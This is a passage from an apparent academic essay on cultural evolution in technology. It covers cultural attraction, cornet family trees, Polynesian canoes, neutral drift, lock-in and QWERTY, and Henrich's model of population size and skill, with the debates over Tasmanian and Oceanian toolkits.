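The proposal also explains why writing is important. A sentence soon changes when people whisper it to one another, but it stays mostly intact when they copy it in writing. Written instructions can also outlast their author and reach many more people than spoken ones.

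The comparison fits Ben and Clara well, but Anna needed no instructions because she had a plough to measure. The separation between code and phenotype is also much weaker in a workshop than in an animal. A blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he develops at the anvil. But if he files down a blade because it catches on stones, he may well forge the next one thinner, in which case a change to the tool has altered the instructions. Vaccari and Barnet quote a similar point from the economist Richard Nelson, that the lines between a design, the working device and its test in use are less sharp than the corresponding lines in biology.

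Korth goes further and claims that every tool, past or present, has a definite place in a family tree, and that this proves tools undergo Darwinian evolution. This does not follow, because a family tree establishes descent but not selection. An attempt to construct a family tree for a brass instrument also makes it doubtful that most artefacts have one.

### Cultural attraction

A design can also persist even though makers keep changing it. The anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed in the 1990s that ideas and practices often remain stable because the people who reconstruct them change them in the same direction. Claidière and colleagues call this tendency "cultural attraction" and call the forms that the changes converge on "attractors".

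They give the example of a lecturer who misspells a word on the board. Students who copied it faithfully would pass the mistake on to anyone who copied them. Most students know the correct spelling and write that instead, so it survives because they don't copy faithfully.

Similar forces affect practical skills. A child who wants to tie her shoes does best to imitate someone exactly, while an experienced cook adapts a new recipe to his own taste from the start. Before making a hook, fishermen imagine how it will work on the local fish, so hooks based on different models may end up alike.

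Claidière and colleagues sketch a simple model of attraction using the word "data", which English speakers pronounce "dar-ta" or "day-ta". In the model, every use of either pronunciation leads to five more uses of the same one, so neither is better at reproducing itself. But each "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", which fits English sound patterns better, whereas each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". If $a$ is the number of uses of "dar-ta" in one round and $b$ the number of uses of "day-ta", the numbers in the next round are

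$$a' = 5a + 0.1b, \qquad b' = 4a + 5b.$$

The proportions stop changing when $b'/a' = b/a$, which gives $(b/a)^2 = 40$. There are then about 6.3 uses of "day-ta" for every "dar-ta", or 86% against 14%. The population reaches these proportions even if only one speaker in a thousand says "day-ta" at the start.

Selection is a special case of this model. If the two numbers that link different pronunciations are close to zero, each pronunciation produces almost only its own kind, and the one that produces more of itself takes over.

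Attraction and selection can lead to the same result. Suppose 20% of the ploughs in a village have curved handles and the rest have straight ones. If smiths copy handles exactly but make six times as many copies of each plough with a curved handle, because farmers prefer them, 60% of the new ploughs will have curved handles. The share will also be 60% if smiths copy every plough once but bend half of the handles they set out to make straight, because a curve feels better in the hand.

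| Generation | Curved handles under selection | Curved handles under attraction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 94% | 90% |

An archaeologist who found ploughs only from the start and from the second generation could not tell whether exact copying or attraction had occurred. But if a fire destroyed all the curved handles, none would appear again under exact copying, whereas under attraction half of the handles in the next generation would be curved.

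Selection therefore explains less about a design when attraction towards it is strong, because the design would reappear regardless of which designs people bought. But attraction is only a pattern, and Claidière and colleagues stress that something else has to explain it, such as the shape of the human hand, the properties of wood or the sounds of a language. In *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction*, Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz accordingly describe the theory as a research agenda for finding causal explanations. Some critics would limit the term "attraction" to the changes that people make during transmission, because a term that also covers selection cannot name an alternative to selection.

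The balance between copying and reconstruction probably varies a lot between technologies. A maker can rediscover a comfortable handle without an example to copy, but nobody can guess the exact pitch of a screw thread that has to fit someone else's nut. Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, thinks this variety is the real obstacle to a unified Darwinian theory of culture, because some cultural cases resemble genetic inheritance more than others.

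### The cornet's family tree

The American palaeontologist Niles Eldredge studied trilobites, which are extinct sea creatures, and collected more than 500 cornets, which are compact relatives of the trumpet. Barnet (2006), in *Do Technical Artefacts Evolve?*, describes how, late in 2002, he analysed the cornets with the program he used for trilobites. Such programs compare possible family trees and choose the one that best accounts for the specimens' features, often the one that requires the fewest separate changes. Eldredge wanted, among other things, to show creationists that the history of designed objects looks quite different from the history of life.

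The branches of the trilobite tree steadily diverged, but the lines for the cornets were badly tangled. Several cornet designs often appeared at once, which in biology would suggest a rare burst of new species. In a 2007 study of cornets and Baltic stringed instruments, Eldredge and Ilya Tëmkin treated frequent borrowing between lineages as a basic difference between artefacts and organisms.

Two features of the cornet show how borrowing breaks a tree. The first cornets with piston valves, from the 1820s, had Stölzel valves, in which the air passes up or down inside the piston. Their bell, the flared end of the tube, was to the right of the valves. In the late 1830s François Périnet invented a valve in which the air passes across the piston, and makers began to use it alongside the Stölzel valve. Around 1855 the Paris maker Antoine Courtois moved the bell to the left, which gave the player's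 left hand a better grip. Other makers copied him, and some of them put a left-hand bell on cheaper cornets that still had Stölzel valves.

Cornets now existed with all four combinations of valve type and bell position. No branching tree can produce all four if each feature changes only once. A tree built by a program must therefore show either makers inventing the same change twice or one line of cornets returning to an earlier form. In fact, makers had copied the left-hand bell from a rival's instrument.

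Revivals cause a different problem. Cornets with a deep bend in the tube, called a shepherd's crook, dominated the second half of the nineteenth century and almost disappeared around 1900. Unlike an extinct species, the design could return, and makers have since revived it. A program that treats shared features as signs of close ancestry may group a modern revival with instruments from a century earlier and miss its more recent ancestors.

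It can even be unclear which objects belong in the tree. Vaccari and Barnet point out that some early computers worked with brass gears and shafts, so a lineage of electronic machines would leave them out. Grouping computers by function does not help much, because the word "computer" once meant a person who did calculations, often for artillery tables, and computers now do many other things.

Selection can still occur when makers borrow designs. The left-hand bell has a fairly clear history of its own, from Courtois to his rivals, and it spread because players and makers preferred it. In this respect it resembles a gene that passes between unrelated bacteria. But the bell's success is separate from that of any particular line of cornets, and a single fitness value for a whole instrument would not distinguish the two.

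Trees work better for some other artefacts. Gray, Greenhill and Ross argued in 2007 that tree-building methods are a more productive way to apply Darwin's ideas to culture than memes, because descent with modification doesn't require meme-like inheritance. They accepted that cultural evolution is often far from tree-like. In the same year, Briggs Buchanan and Mark Collard used early stone projectile points to investigate how people spread through North America. Most studies that compare a tree of cultural traits with the known history of the people who share them have found a close match.

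Even some traditional crafts are exceptions. Trees based on Turkmen and rural Iranian weaving partly contradict written and oral accounts of how the tribes originated, and researchers have found similar mismatches for Californian baskets and Polynesian canoes. A network can represent borrowing better than a tree because its branches can rejoin.

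## What decides which designs survive

A network of cornets can show which makers borrowed from whom, but it doesn't explain why players kept buying some designs and gave up others. A design may disappear because it breaks, because users reject it, because learners imitate somebody else, or because the firm that makes it goes out of business. These processes can favour different designs, and they benefit different people.

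### Failure, choice, imitation and competition

Physical failure can eliminate a design without anyone judging it. The French philosopher Émile Chartier, who wrote as Alain, applied Darwin's reasoning to boats in 1908. As in Dennett's canoe example, a bad boat may drown the people who know how to build it, and natural selection then acts on people who differ in know-how. Shennan gives farming as a larger example in *Canoes and cultural evolution*. In many parts of the world, farmers had more surviving children than hunter-gatherers, and their practices spread with them.

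Discarding designs that fail favours those that keep their users alive, but only against dangers that strike quickly and visibly. A pot whose lead glaze slowly poisons a family still works for cooking, so people keep using it.

Users can drop a design long before it kills anyone. Shennan uses the term "results bias" for people comparing others' results with their own and switching to the method that seems to work better. For example, a farmer who sees straighter furrows next door orders the neighbour's kind of plough. Here selection acts on the product and favours designs that serve the person choosing, as far as that person can judge. A landlord who buys ploughs for his tenants may prefer a cheap one to a light one because he doesn't have to push it himself.

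People also adopt practices without comparing results. According to Shennan, they may copy something because it is easy to remember, because a prestigious person does it (prestige bias), or because most people around them do it (conformist bias). These forms of biased transmission can spread a practice that lowers the number of births, as in Nettle's explanation of small families. Shennan gives the example of celibate priests, whose values spread if they are influential teachers and their pupils tend to become priests and teachers too.

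Houkes points out that conformity can also stop a useful design from spreading. Suppose each apprentice looks at three smiths chosen at random and adopts whichever plough most of them make. If 10% of smiths make a new and better plough, the chance that at least two of the three make it is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The new plough's share falls to 2.8% in the next generation and to about 0.2% in the one after. If 60% of smiths had already made it, the same habit would have raised its share to 65%. Following the majority may save each apprentice the effort of experimenting, but when all apprentices do it, a better plough can disappear.

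In industrial economies, firms compete as well as products. In the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), firms follow routines, or settled ways of producing, pricing, investing and doing research. Profitable firms expand and unprofitable ones shrink, so profitable routines become more common even if no manager understands why they work. If two firms start with the same output and one grows by 10% a year and the other by 2%, the faster-growing firm produces 68% of their combined output after ten years, even though neither has changed its routines.

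Nelson and Winter described their theory as Lamarckian because it also lets firms search for better routines when profits fall. Competition between firms directly serves their owners. Customers benefit when a firm profits by offering them something better, but a firm can also profit by buying up its rivals' patents or dumping its waste in a river.

### The canoes of Polynesia

Researchers can look for selection in a traditional technology by studying Polynesian canoes. People from a single culture began to settle the islands some 2,500 to 3,000 years ago, and their descendants then lived in relative isolation. Rogers and Ehrlich (2008), in *Natural selection and cultural rates of change*, asked whether the parts of a canoe that affect survival had changed at a different rate from its decoration.

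They used a 1930s survey, compiled by the anthropologists Alfred Haddon and James Hornell from explorers' accounts and museum pieces, to record whether each of 134 features was present in Fiji and in each of ten Polynesian island groups. They classed 96 features as functional, such as how builders attached the outrigger, and 38 as symbolic, such as carved figureheads and painted paddles.

They then measured how far the canoes of each pair of island groups had diverged by dividing the number of features found in only one of the two groups by the number found in at least one. If one group has features A, B, C and D and another has C, D and E, three of the five features (A, B and E) are found in only one group, so the distance is 0.6.

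Across the 55 possible pairs, the functional distances were smaller than the symbolic ones. Standard tests made the difference look overwhelming, but they assume independent observations, and each island group appears in ten pairs. Rogers and Ehrlich therefore shuffled the labels "functional" and "symbolic" among the features 10,000 times. Only 56 shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one.

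Their explanation comes from genetics. Proteins that are very important to survival tend to change slowly, because most of their mutations are harmful and get removed by selection. Simulations suggest that about half the people on long ocean voyages may have died, so a bad new outrigger could have disappeared quickly along with its crew. On this account, selection kept the functional features from changing much, while the decorations could vary freely.

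Shennan accepts the pattern but points out that it doesn't show how selection worked. Builders of poor canoes may have drowned, or people may have watched different canoes perform and copied the better ones. Copying would probably have changed designs much faster, so a dated series of canoes might distinguish the two explanations, but the survey has none. Rogers and Ehrlich concede that careful choices by builders could have produced the same result. *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples* also notes that selection on canoe structure is hard to separate from biases in transmission. Builders may also have been so cautious that they rarely tried anything new, which would have left little variation to select from.

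The decorations are also a doubtful standard of comparison. Rogers and Ehrlich suggest that islanders may have changed them deliberately to distinguish themselves from their neighbours. If so, decoration would have changed faster than structure even without selection on structure. Rogers and Ehrlich also predicted only that the two rates would differ, not which would be faster, because selection slows change when it removes bad novelties and speeds it up when it spreads good ones.

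In *Inheritance, ecology and the evolution of the canoes of east Oceania*, Beheim and Bell (2011) report a published criticism that many random or directional processes could have produced the same difference in rates. They reworked the data into 65 features and compared 27 statistical models. For the features as a whole, models that combined the order of settlement with the type of island received 99% of the weight of evidence. New Zealand shows why the type of island might matter. Its trees were so large that builders could make a stable hull from a single trunk, and they eventually gave up outriggers and double hulls. None of the models explained decoration well, though only four decorative features remained in the analysis.

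Beheim and Bell also warn that such results may depend on how researchers code the features. New Zealand and Hawaii have the fewest recorded features, perhaps because the survey focused on designs that had spread across the region and missed local inventions.

The canoe data are reasonable evidence that practical demands constrain design, but much weaker evidence that bad designs disappeared because their users drowned. Builders could have worked out what suited their timber and reefs, or reshaped the designs they copied towards the same practical forms. Such reshaping would be cultural attraction, and *Cultural selection and biased transformation* (Mesoudi, 2020) treats that as a separate dynamic from selection.

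### Telling selection from random copying

Designs can also spread by chance. To claim that selection favoured a motif on a pot, an archaeologist needs to know what would have happened if potters had copied one another at random.

*Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) models a population of $N$ people, each with one variant, such as a pottery motif. In every round, $N$ newcomers replace them. Each newcomer invents a new variant with probability $\mu$ and otherwise copies a randomly chosen person from the previous round. The model is called neutral because no variant has an advantage.

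Some variants become very popular anyway. If three potters use one motif and a single potter uses another, a newcomer is three times as likely to copy the motif with three users, so a lucky gain in one round carries over into the next. In simulations of 1,000 rounds, the popularity of variants came close to a power law,

$$P(v) = \frac{C}{v^{\alpha}},$$

where $P(v)$ is the proportion of variants that have frequency $v$, and $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants. If $\alpha$ is 2, variants with 100 users are a hundred times rarer than variants with 10. On a graph with logarithmic scales the points form a straight line, and $\alpha$ is its steepness. In the simulations $\alpha$ was usually between 1.5 and 2. It depended on the product $N\mu$, the number of new variants per round, so a large population of conservative potters can produce the same pattern as a small population of inventive ones.

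Bentley and colleagues found power laws in the first names of 6.3 million Americans and in the pottery motifs of early farming villages in western Germany. The names also allowed them to test a prediction. From their simulations they derived a rule for the difference in steepness between two groups,

$$\alpha_1-\alpha_2 = 0.1042\,\ln\frac{N_1\mu_1}{N_2\mu_2}.$$

The census sample had 4,275 female names and 1,219 male ones. If these totals are a guide to the rate of new names, the rule gives a difference of 0.13. The actual difference in lists of baby names was 0.14.

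Technology fitted the model less well. When Bentley and colleagues treated citations of earlier patents as acts of copying, the rarely cited patents did not follow a power law. The line for compact-disc patents was also so steep that reproducing it in the model would have required about 1.4 million new variants per round. The researchers suggest the rules requiring applicants to cite relevant patents may be responsible. The model was better at predicting how the steepness would differ between groups of patents.

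Even a perfect match would not prove that people chose at random. Parents may choose names carefully, one couple to honour a grandmother and another because they admire a film star. If their reasons are varied enough, the totals can look just like those from random copying. Bentley and colleagues themselves note that some kinds of selection in a changing environment are often indistinguishable from the neutral model.

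They also distinguish the variants in use from all the variants people could have used. Red and green plough handles may be equally good, but nobody would buy a plough with a leather blade. Selection may have removed every bad design before an archaeologist counts the variants, leaving only designs that are equally good.

More detailed tests check for departures from neutrality. In the model, the chance that two randomly chosen people share a variant is $1/(1+2N\mu)$. With 250 potters, each with a 1 in 125 chance of inventing a new motif, $N\mu$ is 2 and two randomly chosen potters have a one in five chance of sharing a motif. More sharing than this would suggest that potters conform, and less would suggest that they prefer novelty. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* describes how the archaeologist Fraser Neiman brought a related test of diversity from genetics to archaeology in the 1990s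 and applied it to decorated pottery from southern Illinois.

Another approach is to follow each variant over time. The power law describes how many motifs are popular, but not how quickly they rose or fell in popularity. Kandler and Shennan (2013) examined changes in the frequencies of decorations on early Neolithic pottery from central Europe, and found that the neutral model did not describe them adequately. The German villages that seemed to fit the model belonged to the same pottery tradition.

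### Lock-in

Chance can also decide between designs that are not equally good. W. Brian Arthur explained how in "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events" (1989). A technology has increasing returns if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. A common make of plough, for example, is easier to repair because every smith stocks its parts.

Suppose two new plough designs, A and B, come on the market. Hill farmers value A at 10 points and B at 7, while valley farmers value A at 7 and B at 12. Each sale of a design adds one point to its value for later buyers. There are as many hill farmers as valley farmers, they arrive in random order, and each buys the plough worth more to him at that moment.

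| Sales so far | Hill farmer buys | Valley farmer buys |
|---|---|---|
| B ahead by 4 or more | B | B |
| B ahead by 3 to A ahead by 5 | A | B |
| A ahead by 6 or more | A | A |

At first the farmers buy according to their own needs, and A's lead rises or falls by one with each sale. If A happens to get six sales ahead, A is worth at least 13 points to a valley farmer when B is worth 12, so he buys A as well. From then on everyone buys A, and its lead can only grow. Likewise, if B gets four sales ahead, everyone buys B from then on.

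B would be the better standard for the district. If all the farmers used the same plough, the benefit from shared parts would be the same for either, but apart from that, A would be worth an average of 8.5 points to them and B 9.5. A still wins 40% of the time, which is B's winning distance divided by the sum of the two distances, 4/(4 + 6). The market settles on one plough after an average of 24 sales.

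Each farmer in this example buys the plough that is worth more to him at the time, so none of them makes a mistake. But each purchase also changes what the ploughs are worth to later buyers, which the farmer has no reason to consider. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, the winning plough may score low on $S$, because its success depends heavily on the order in which the farmers arrived.

The example relies on the strong assumptions that the benefit of each extra sale never diminishes, that farmers cannot coordinate, and that the makers of B do not cut its price or give away the first few ploughs to get ahead.

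### The QWERTY keyboard

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard layout, whose history the economic historian Paul David told in "Clio and the Economics of QWERTY" (1985). Christopher Latham Sholes and his associates developed the layout around 1870, partly to stop their machine's typebars from jamming. Typists then learned to touch-type on it. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. The layout stayed in use even after typewriters no longer jammed in the same way.

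August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited wartime US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to Dvorak's keyboard became so much faster that the retraining paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. If that was right, offices had spent decades using an inferior keyboard because of events in the nineteenth century.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990). They argued that the Navy had not compared the two groups of typists fairly, and that Dvorak himself, then a naval officer, had probably been involved in the experiments. They gave more weight to Earle Strong's 1956 study for the US government. Strong retrained one group of typists on Dvorak's layout, gave another group extra practice on QWERTY, and found no advantage in retraining. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that QWERTY had faced competition from other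 layouts in its early years, including in public typing contests.

They also argued that if retraining really paid for itself in ten days, any large employer could have profited from it without waiting for the rest of the world to switch. Users may stay with a slightly worse design because switching would cost more than it would gain them, and in that case staying is not a mistake.

This reply is compatible with David's account of how the layout became entrenched. Typists and offices did have reasons to follow one another, and a different start could have led to a different keyboard. But QWERTY is poor evidence that lock-in causes large losses, because nobody has shown convincingly that it is much worse than its rivals. Such losses are possible in Arthur's model. Finding out how common they are requires tests of losing designs that the inventors did not help to run.

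### When spread and usefulness part

A design's popularity is therefore limited evidence that it is useful to people. More useful designs tend to be more popular when users can judge a design, bear the consequences of their choice and switch easily. If any of these conditions fails, a less useful design can become the more popular one.

Buyers often cannot judge quality directly, so they rely on a proxy, an easily measured sign of what they want. Suppose half of the 100 ploughs in a market are soundly made. Careful smiths tend to polish their work, so 30 of the 40 polished ploughs are sound, but only 20 of the 60 plain ones are. If smiths make exact copies of only the polished ploughs, the share of sound ploughs rises from 50% to 75%. Careless smiths then notice that polished ploughs sell and start polishing too. Once polished ploughs are no more likely to be sound than plain ones, choosing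 them no longer improves quality, and if smiths spend less time forging so that they can polish, ploughs get worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

In *The sterile society*, Yong, Groome and Tan (2026) call an extreme version of this process "hyperselection". They argue that modern technology makes it much easier to find proxies and compete on them, and that strategies which do badly on the proxy then disappear, along with whatever else they were good for. A medieval merchant also pursued profit, but slow news and poor information limited how precisely he could pursue it. Users of dating platforms can compare many people on a few visible traits, such as looks and wealth. Yong and colleagues regard AI systems, including recommendation algorithms, as the most advanced case so far, because what attracts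 attention in one round guides what people see in the next.

Their paper is theoretical and reports no new data. It illustrates the idea with examples from scientific publishing, football and city streets, many of them drawn from other critics. The part about proxies is well founded because it follows from the same reasoning as the polished ploughs. The claim that competition is making human culture more uniform needs measurements of variety over time, and the patent record doesn't obviously support it. Youn and colleagues found that the share of United States patents that combine technologies in a new way stayed roughly steady up to 2010. But patents may be a favourable case for finding novelty, because an invention has to be new to get one, while a song or a coffee shop doesn't have to be new at all.

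## How the number of learners affects technology

A useful technology can also disappear because too few people learn how to make it. Henrich (2004) modelled this process in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* to explain how cumulative culture grows and sometimes shrinks. Cumulative culture is know-how that people build up over generations and that no one could invent alone. The model has strongly influenced archaeology and is short enough to work through in full.

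### Henrich's model

Suppose the people of an island make fishing nets, and each maker has a level of skill, $z$. In every generation, $N$ learners try to copy the best net-maker of the previous generation. They can watch her hands and examine her nets, but they have to guess the rest, so most end up less skilled than she is, though a few become more skilled through luck or experiment.

In Henrich's model, $\alpha$ is how far the most common result of copying falls short of the best maker's skill, and $\beta$ is how widely the learners' results scatter. If a knot is hard and everyone makes the same mistake, $\alpha$ is large and $\beta$ is small, but if people make many different mistakes, both are large. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the side of high skill.

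The rest follows from the Price equation. The average of a Gumbel distribution lies $0.577\beta$ above its peak, so the average learner ends up $\alpha - 0.577\beta$ below the maker she copied. This loss is the transmission term. Since everyone copies the best maker, the selection term is the gap between her skill and the average skill of her generation. In a group of $N$ people, that gap is $\beta \ln N$ on average, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is therefore

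$$\Delta\bar{z} = \underbrace{\beta \ln N}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{(-\alpha + 0.577\beta)}_{\text{transmission}} = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N).$$

More learners help because the best of a larger group is likely to be further above the average. The benefit grows slowly, since each doubling of $N$ adds about $0.69\beta$, whether the number rises from 2 to 4 or from 2,000 to 4,000. Scatter also helps because some deviations are improvements that the next generation can copy.

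Average skill rises if $N$ is greater than

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

and falls if $N$ is smaller. The threshold depends only on the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$, which is higher for crafts that are harder to learn.

| $\alpha/\beta$ | Learners needed | Chance that a given learner surpasses the best maker | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
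|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | 1 in 400 | +2.87β | +1.49β |
| 7 | 616 | 1 in 1,100 | +1.87β | +0.49β |
| 8 | 1,670 | 1 in 3,000 | +0.87β | −0.52β |
| 9 | 4,550 | 1 in 8,100 | −0.13β | −1.52β |

If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, a craft with a ratio of 8 starts to decline, while a craft with a ratio of 7 keeps improving, but more slowly. The model can therefore explain why a community gets worse at some crafts and better at others during the same centuries.

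Henrich estimated that each Tasmanian craft had 800 to 1,000 learners. He started from about 4,000 inhabitants, left out the children, assumed that men and women learned different crafts, and for the lower figure also left out older people. Both estimates fall between the thresholds for ratios of 7 and 8. A craft could thus have survived in Tasmania if one learner in 1,100 surpassed the best maker of the previous generation, but declined if only one in 3,000 did. Nobody has measured these odds directly for any Tasmanian craft, though Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists would one day estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The model shows that isolation could have caused losses, but without such estimates one can always pick a ratio that makes a particular craft decline.

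The model also needs the best maker to be extraordinarily skilled. With a ratio of 7, she is about five standard deviations above her average pupil. The height of adult men has a standard deviation of about 7 cm, so a man equally far above average would be about 35 cm taller than average. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) similarly objects that the model works as claimed only if people reach implausibly high levels of skill.

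### The Tasmanian record

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs and several kinds of net.

Part of this difference seems to have arisen after the separation. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, but fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools vanish from the record about 3,500 years ago. Over the same period, the stone tools became smaller and finer. Fish bones also disappear from Tasmanian sites, although one archaeologist has suggested that the bones came from the stomachs of seals and that the Tasmanians never fished. Henrich replies that his argument doesn't depend on fishing.

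Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up tools that were no longer worth the effort in their climate. Henrich compares them with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in an even harsher maritime climate and ate similar animals, but used bows, barbed spears, nets and sewn clothing. The Ona and Yahgan were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in touch with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes climate an unlikely explanation, but it cannot show that population size and contact explain the difference, because the two regions also had different histories.

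Chance could also remove a tool from a small population, as in the neutral model of pottery motifs. But people can reinvent a lost tool, and the Tasmanians had thousands of years to do so. In Henrich's model, reinvention isn't enough to keep a tool in use. Someone may make a good barbed spear, but the copies get worse with each generation until nobody bothers to make them.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues dispute that the Tasmanians lost their most difficult crafts. They say that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have abandoned. Making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. Later Tasmanians still wove baskets and made waterproof shelters, bark canoes and necklaces of pierced shells, all of which were probably harder to learn.

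This is a serious problem for the Tasmanian case, since the Tasmanians may never have had many of the other items on Henrich's list. Low numbers could have stopped them from developing such tools, but then there is no decline to explain. Vaesen and colleagues also call the Tasmanians' canoes seaworthy, whereas Henrich describes them as crude rafts that women pulled through cold water while swimming. Neither side has measured how hard it was to learn to make the canoes.

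### Whom learners copy

Henrich admits that learners don't always copy the most skilled person, as his model assumes. He considers the assumption cautious, because if skills decline even when everyone chooses the best teacher, they should also decline when people choose badly. But the connection between skill and population size depends mostly on this assumption. In simulations reported by Vaesen and colleagues, the number of learners makes no difference to skill when people copy only their parents or only the most common practice. When people copy others at random, the connection appears only for some population sizes.

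Henrich had considered learning from parents himself. If a share $p$ of learning comes from the best maker and the rest from parents, his equation becomes

$$\Delta\bar{z} = p\,[-\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)].$$

If only a fifth of learning comes from the best maker, skill changes a fifth as fast, but the threshold stays the same. This fits the simulations, because $p$ is zero when people copy only their parents. The question is therefore whether enough learners in small societies seek out the best makers. Several studies have found that children learn most crafts from their parents, though Henrich doubts the methods behind some of the high estimates. There is evidence from Fiji that people prefer to learn fishing and yam-growing from those who are good at them. Hunters elsewhere may learn from fathers, uncles, siblings or unrelated people.

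Vaesen and colleagues add that skill can improve. A community that has lost its best net-makers could practise more, accept a smaller catch or trade for food, rather than give up nets for a simpler method.

Experiments let researchers vary the number of people a learner can copy. The groups are tiny, but in Henrich's equation an eightfold increase from 2 people to 16 matters as much as one from 500 to 4,000. In 2013, Maxime Derex and his colleagues published a study of 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. The students designed virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, and they could look at another member's design after seeing how the members ranked. The researchers found that larger groups did better. In *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014), Andersson and Read reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger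 groups had done worse.

Other experiments supported Henrich. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes one by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues. People who could learn complex tasks such as knot-tying from five others made much more progress over the generations than people who could learn from only one. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi had 80 people solve jigsaw puzzles and also found an advantage for larger groups.

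Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, suspected that these results depended on how easily people could ignore poor models. They asked 543 students to make paper planes in chains of eight generations. Each student saw one, two or four planes from the previous generation and could not skip the bad ones. Everyone had the same average time per plane, so students with more models were not rushed. Another group worked alone and made eight planes each.

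| Planes to learn from | Change in average flight distance, first to eighth generation |
|---|---|
| Only one's own | +1.38 m |
| One | +1.21 m |
| Two | +0.22 m |
| Four | −0.23 m |

The larger groups did have what Henrich's model requires. Their planes varied more, and their best first-generation plane flew further. Students in every condition also copied good planes more closely than bad ones. But the more planes they saw, the less their own plane resembled any of them. Fay and colleagues suggest that four designs were too many to remember, though they could not rule out that students were combining features of several planes.

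The experiments therefore test two different things. Extra models often help when people can pick out the best design and study it alone. But if people have to take in all the designs at once, extra models can make each design harder to copy, which raises $\alpha$. Henrich's equation leaves out this effect because it treats $\alpha$ and $N$ as independent.

### Counting tools and their parts

Islands offer a more natural test, because it is easier to say how many people lived on an island than how many learners a mainland village could draw on. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd studied the fishing and shellfish gear of ten Oceanian societies around the time of early European contact. They found that smaller populations had fewer and simpler tools. The number of tool types ranged from 13 in Malekula to 71 in Hawaii. Kline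 and Boyd also counted the working parts of each tool. The science writer Ridley gives the examples of a stick for prying clams off a reef, with one part, and a baited bamboo crab trap, with 16.

Ten societies are a small sample, and critics question the result. Dwight Read argues in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) that neither the Oceanic nor the Tasmanian data support Henrich's model. Vaesen and colleagues point out that larger societies also tend to have more specialists. A full-time canoe-builder can master a harder craft because he practises it all day, even if few people learn it. A large population would then have complicated tools despite having few learners per craft.

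The evidence that population size matters is weaker for foragers, people who live by hunting and gathering. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex toolkits. Two supported population size, the one by Kline and Boyd and another of 45 food-producing societies. The other six, which included studies of foragers, did not. In four of those six, the only factor that mattered was environmental risk, the danger that a source of food will fail. Where this danger is high, people may need specialised tools that work reliably. *Tool use as adaptation* describes one such result for foragers in North America.

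Farmers and herders seem to be different. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* analyses 40 groups and finds that population size accounts for 27% of the variation in how many food-getting tools they have and 39% of the variation in those tools' total number of parts. Environmental risk had no clear effect once the analysis included population size.

Kline and Boyd answered the negative results then available for foragers by pointing out that $N$ is the number of people who learn from one another, and that studies of continental groups had no data on contact between groups. A band of 200 people who often meet their neighbours may have thousands of potential teachers. This is a fair defence of the model, but it also applies to favourable results, because correlating toolkits with group size doesn't test the model properly unless contact is measured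 too.

The tests also count parts, whereas Henrich's model concerns how hard a skill is to learn. Vaesen and Houkes (2017), in *Complexity and technological evolution*, collect nine definitions of technological complexity and show that these can conflict. A one-piece wooden spear is fairly easy to make, but hunting with it takes great skill. A car with an automatic gearbox has more parts than one with a manual gearbox but is easier to drive. In the 1980s the company W&T Avery redesigned its shop scales to do the same job with far fewer components, without losing any know-how.

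A model's result can depend on how complexity is defined. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* defines it by how densely the parts of a technology interact. Under this definition, population size has a much smaller role, according to Vaesen and Houkes.

Vaesen and Houkes also question whether technology generally becomes more complex, which many of these models set out to explain. European recipes gained steps and ingredients from medieval to modern times, and the rising number of codes per patent may be another sign of growing complexity. But archaeologists who examined 11,667 stone artefacts from a cave on Flores, spanning about 95,000 years, found that the typical number of blows needed to make one stayed the same. Measures of software complexity give mixed results. They conclude that the evidence is too limited to decide, and suggest studying efficiency or diversity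 instead. An Inuit harpoon with an extra float, for example, has more parts but may be harder to aim.

*Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* (2023) calls the proposed link between population and toolkits "highly debated" and lists several ways it could arise. Large groups may contain more inventors, or more people who remember each tool, and neither explanation requires learners to copy the best maker. *Life on the edge* (2026), a study of early hunter-gatherers on Malta, still listed reduced cultural diversity among the risks for small, isolated groups, but did not test the idea.

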